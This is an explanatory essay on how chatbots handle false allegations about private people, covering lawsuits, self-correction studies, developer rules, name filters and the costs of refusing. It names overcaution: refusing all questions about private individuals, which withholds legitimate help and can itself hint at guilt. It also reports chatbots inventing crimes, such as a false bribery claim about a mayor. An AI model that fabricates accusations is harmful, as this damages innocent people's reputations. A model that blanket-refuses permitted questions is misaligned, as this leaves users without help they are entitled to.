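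The law may not require this much care. One summary in Keene's lawsuit stated that he had been convicted of drug trafficking, and the court did not let that part of his claim go forward. According to the ruling, he had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, so the judge presumably thought the statement was close enough to the truth. But the summary left out that the conviction had been expunged, which an employer would probably want to know.

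A model should cite a page only after checking that it supports the claim, because readers may not check it themselves. Google argued that people could have followed the link and seen that Keene's summaries were wrong. The judge answered that without a reason for doubt, "many ordinary users would not conduct that further research". He also thought a citation suggests that the summary reliably describes the source. Both are a judge's expectations about readers, not measurements, but they are plausible.

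### An accusation that the user brings

Users sometimes supply the accusation themselves. A woman may tell a chatbot that her new flatmate was fired for stealing and ask for more information about him. If the chatbot has none, it should neither confirm the accusation nor add to it by suggesting motives or describing how thieves typically behave.

In the robbery video experiment, the chatbot that agreed with witnesses caused the most false memories. That result gives moderately strong support for this advice, and the mechanism seems likely to apply to accusations too.

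A better response would acknowledge what she wrote, tell her that the model has no information about it, and ask whether she saw the theft herself or heard about it from someone. The question may help her keep track of where the story came from, though this is untested.

A model can decline to confirm an accusation without treating the user as a liar. If someone writes that her partner hits her, the model can give her the help she needs to stay safe without judging whether the partner is guilty. Demanding proof would be cruel and useless, since she has far more information about it than any model has.

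### Writing a complaint or a warning

A user may also want help wording an accusation. This differs from asking the model for facts, because the user is the source and may well have seen what happened. Refusing would mostly hurt people who write badly, since articulate accusers would manage without help.

When drafting a complaint, the model should keep to what the user reports and separate it from what the user concludes. A trading standards officer can check the statement "I paid him £3,000 on 3 March, and by 14 April he had not started work." "He is a fraudster who preys on pensioners" adds a motive and several victims. If the user did not mention other victims, the model has made them up, and the user's signed complaint now contains a false allegation.

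The recipient matters too. A regulator or employer who receives a complaint can hear the other side, but the hundreds of people who see a post in a neighbourhood group probably won't. A model can reasonably help with both, while suggesting the complaint first and being stricter about unsupported claims in the post.

There is little evidence on this question. In experiments, readers found false claims written by an AI at most slightly more believable than those written by people, so the quality of a model's prose is not a strong reason for it to refuse to discuss a private person. Beyond that, the decision is a judgment about fairness, and developers could reasonably choose different rules.

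### How well chatbots correct themselves

A model that has made a false allegation may get a chance to withdraw it in the same conversation. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who makes the correction. Participants spent about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that chatted about their day and then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. They later received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

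| Source of the correction | Drop in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All the ratings used seven-point scales. The three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But participants trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty.

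Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixes an error without damaging a chatbot's credibility, but their data don't fully support this. Participants rated Drew only after the correction, and no group saw the error go uncorrected. Trust was higher after a self-correction than after an outside correction, but it may have fallen in all three groups. The paper also reports 120 participants, while its statistics imply that the analysis covered 102.

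The drop in belief is encouraging for someone falsely accused. A correction from the chatbot seems to work about as well as one from elsewhere, and it is much more likely to reach the person who read the accusation. Users' continued trust in the chatbot is less clearly a good thing. A chatbot that has just made up a crime should lose some credibility, and a user who admires its honesty may be more likely to believe what it says about the next applicant.

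The study also doesn't test the hardest step, because the researchers had programmed Drew to correct a known error. A real model would first have to detect that its claim about a stranger had no basis, and a model that could do this reliably might not have made the claim. A user can prompt the model to check again by asking for its source, but users are unlikely to ask unless they already have doubts.

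*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) examines whether discussing false claims with a chatbot teaches people to recognise them on their own. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions. In each, they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones without help.

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy on that item by 21 percentage points on average. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But participants' accuracy on new items, which they judged without the chatbot, was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

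The chatbot may not have made participants worse at judging news. Everyone in the study used it, so there is no comparison with people who judged news for a month without it, and boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 7 points, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that participants got no better at judging news on their own.

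A chatbot can therefore probably persuade a user that a rumour about a neighbour is false, but the user may be no warier of the next rumour. Participants also had good reason to defer to this chatbot, because the researchers had removed in advance the items it misjudged. Users who habitually accept an AI's judgments will also accept its wrong judgments about people.

### A good correction and a poor one

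Suppose a chatbot has told a landlord that Tom Adler, an invented applicant, was convicted of fraud in 2019, and the claim then turns out to have no basis. A poor correction might read like this:

> Some of my earlier statements about Tom Adler may have been inaccurate, and I apologise for any confusion. There is currently no confirmed evidence that he committed fraud. I suggest consulting official sources before making a decision.

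A better one would be:

> Earlier I told you that Tom Adler was convicted of fraud in 2019. That was wrong. I had no information about him, and I didn't base the claim on any court record or news report. The claim gives you no reason to think he is dishonest. If you wrote it down or told anyone, could you correct that too?

The poor version withdraws a statement without identifying it. "Currently no confirmed evidence" sounds as if an investigation is under way and might find something. The advice to consult official sources leaves the landlord to do the checking, and if he finds nothing, he may wonder whether he looked in the right place.

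The better correction repeats the allegation, because the landlord has already seen it, and explains that the claim never had any basis. The mock trial with the inaudible recording suggests this explanation should help, although Connor Desai's experiments on explaining errors give some reason for doubt. The correction names no alternative culprit, because there was no fraud to explain. If the chatbot had confused two men, it should say so without adding details about the other man.

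The sentence about dishonesty addresses the finding that corrections repair beliefs about an event better than beliefs about a person's character. The final sentence is there because notes and conversations persist after the chat window closes. Both sentences seem sensible, but nobody appears to have tested either, and no experiment has compared the two drafts.

The correction also has to be true. If a model had no information about Adler, it had no grounds for accusing him, but the accusation could still happen to be correct. Unless somebody has checked, "I had no basis for that" is more honest than "That was wrong". It should serve Adler almost as well, because a reader who accepts it has no reason left to hold the claim against him.

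### What the developers' rules ask for

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, says OpenAI is "committed to safeguarding individuals' privacy". The August 2026 update bears more directly on false allegations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The update should cover loaded questions like "What was X convicted of?"

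Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a model should weigh individual privacy against other values and acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google has said the app should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Google did not list reputation, although someone falsely reported to have a fraud conviction could easily lose their job.

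Private individuals need rules about both privacy and accuracy, because the two solve different problems. A privacy rule may stop a model from revealing a real but long-forgotten conviction, but it doesn't cover an invented crime, which isn't private information about anyone. An accuracy rule forbids inventing the crime but allows the model to reveal the old conviction.

The rules also have to allow for users who supply personal information themselves. The blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier edition of the spec restricted sensitive personal data but allowed models to transform text containing it. On that reading, a model could edit a user's complaint about a builder even though it shouldn't supply the same details about him unprompted.

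Published rules for models don't show how the models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company writes its rules, describes them as a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

### Blocking a name

Developers can also stop a system from producing a particular name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was the name of an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case that he had helped to expose.

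This kind of filter is crude but dependable. It works regardless of what the model has learned, and it catches new variations of the allegation that a filter for one sentence would miss. It may be the quickest way to help someone whom a chatbot keeps accusing of murder.

A filter that blocks a person's name also blocks everyone who shares it, along with every true and harmless statement about them. David Mayer, a name many people share, was one of those blocked in 2024, and OpenAI said a tool had flagged it by mistake. A filter also protects only people who have found out about an allegation and persuaded the company to act. An unexplained error can make users curious about what the company is hiding. It would be kinder to the person for the system to say plainly that it has no reliable information.

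### The case against caution

People have good reasons to ask about strangers. A tenant is about to hand over a deposit, a woman is meeting a man she knows only from an app, and a pensioner is choosing someone to repair the roof. A true accusation from an earlier victim could spare any of them harm. A model that refuses to discuss any private individual protects dishonest builders as well as honest ones, and may send the user to a neighbourhood gossip or a less careful chatbot.

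The strength of this objection depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about 1,000 different landlords, ten of whom have court judgments against them for keeping deposits. Under the made-up figures used earlier, a chatbot reports 20% of real cases and invents one for about one person in 100, so it would correctly warn two tenants and falsely accuse about ten landlords. If it mentioned a case only when it had a source that clearly matched the landlord, and this cut the inventions to one in 1,000, it would still warn the same two tenants but falsely accuse only about one landlord. This chatbot would be more useful than one that refused every question, and arguably fairer.

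Legal pressure could push developers towards refusing anyway. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) argues that after the Munich ruling, AI search tools will become more cautious and stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. This is a prediction in a marketing publication, not a finding. Such omissions would hurt a small firm that depends on recommendations. Most private individuals lose nothing when a chatbot leaves them out of an answer, but a self-employed plumber might lose work.

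Refusing to answer can also harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose a chatbot refuses when its safety rules detect something sensitive, and this happens for half of the people who have committed a crime but only 5% of everyone else. A refusal is then ten times as likely if the person has committed a crime. A reader who works this out, and who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the person had committed a crime, should raise that to about 9%, even though the chatbot has accused nobody.

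The hint disappears if the chatbot refuses equally often for both groups, but then the chatbot helps nobody. It could instead report a relevant case when it has a good source and otherwise reply that it has no reliable information. This reply shouldn't raise suspicion, because the chatbot would have mentioned a well-documented case if it had found one. The reply also doesn't show that the person has done nothing wrong, since most cheated tenants never go to court, and the chatbot should tell this to a user who is about to rely on it.

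The chatbot can still help the user decide what to do without any information about the person. It can tell the pensioner how to check a builder's insurance and why not to pay the full price in advance. It can suggest that the tenant speak to the previous tenant and find out whether the law protects the deposit. It can advise the woman to meet her date in a public place and tell a friend where she is going, which is worth doing even if his record is clean.
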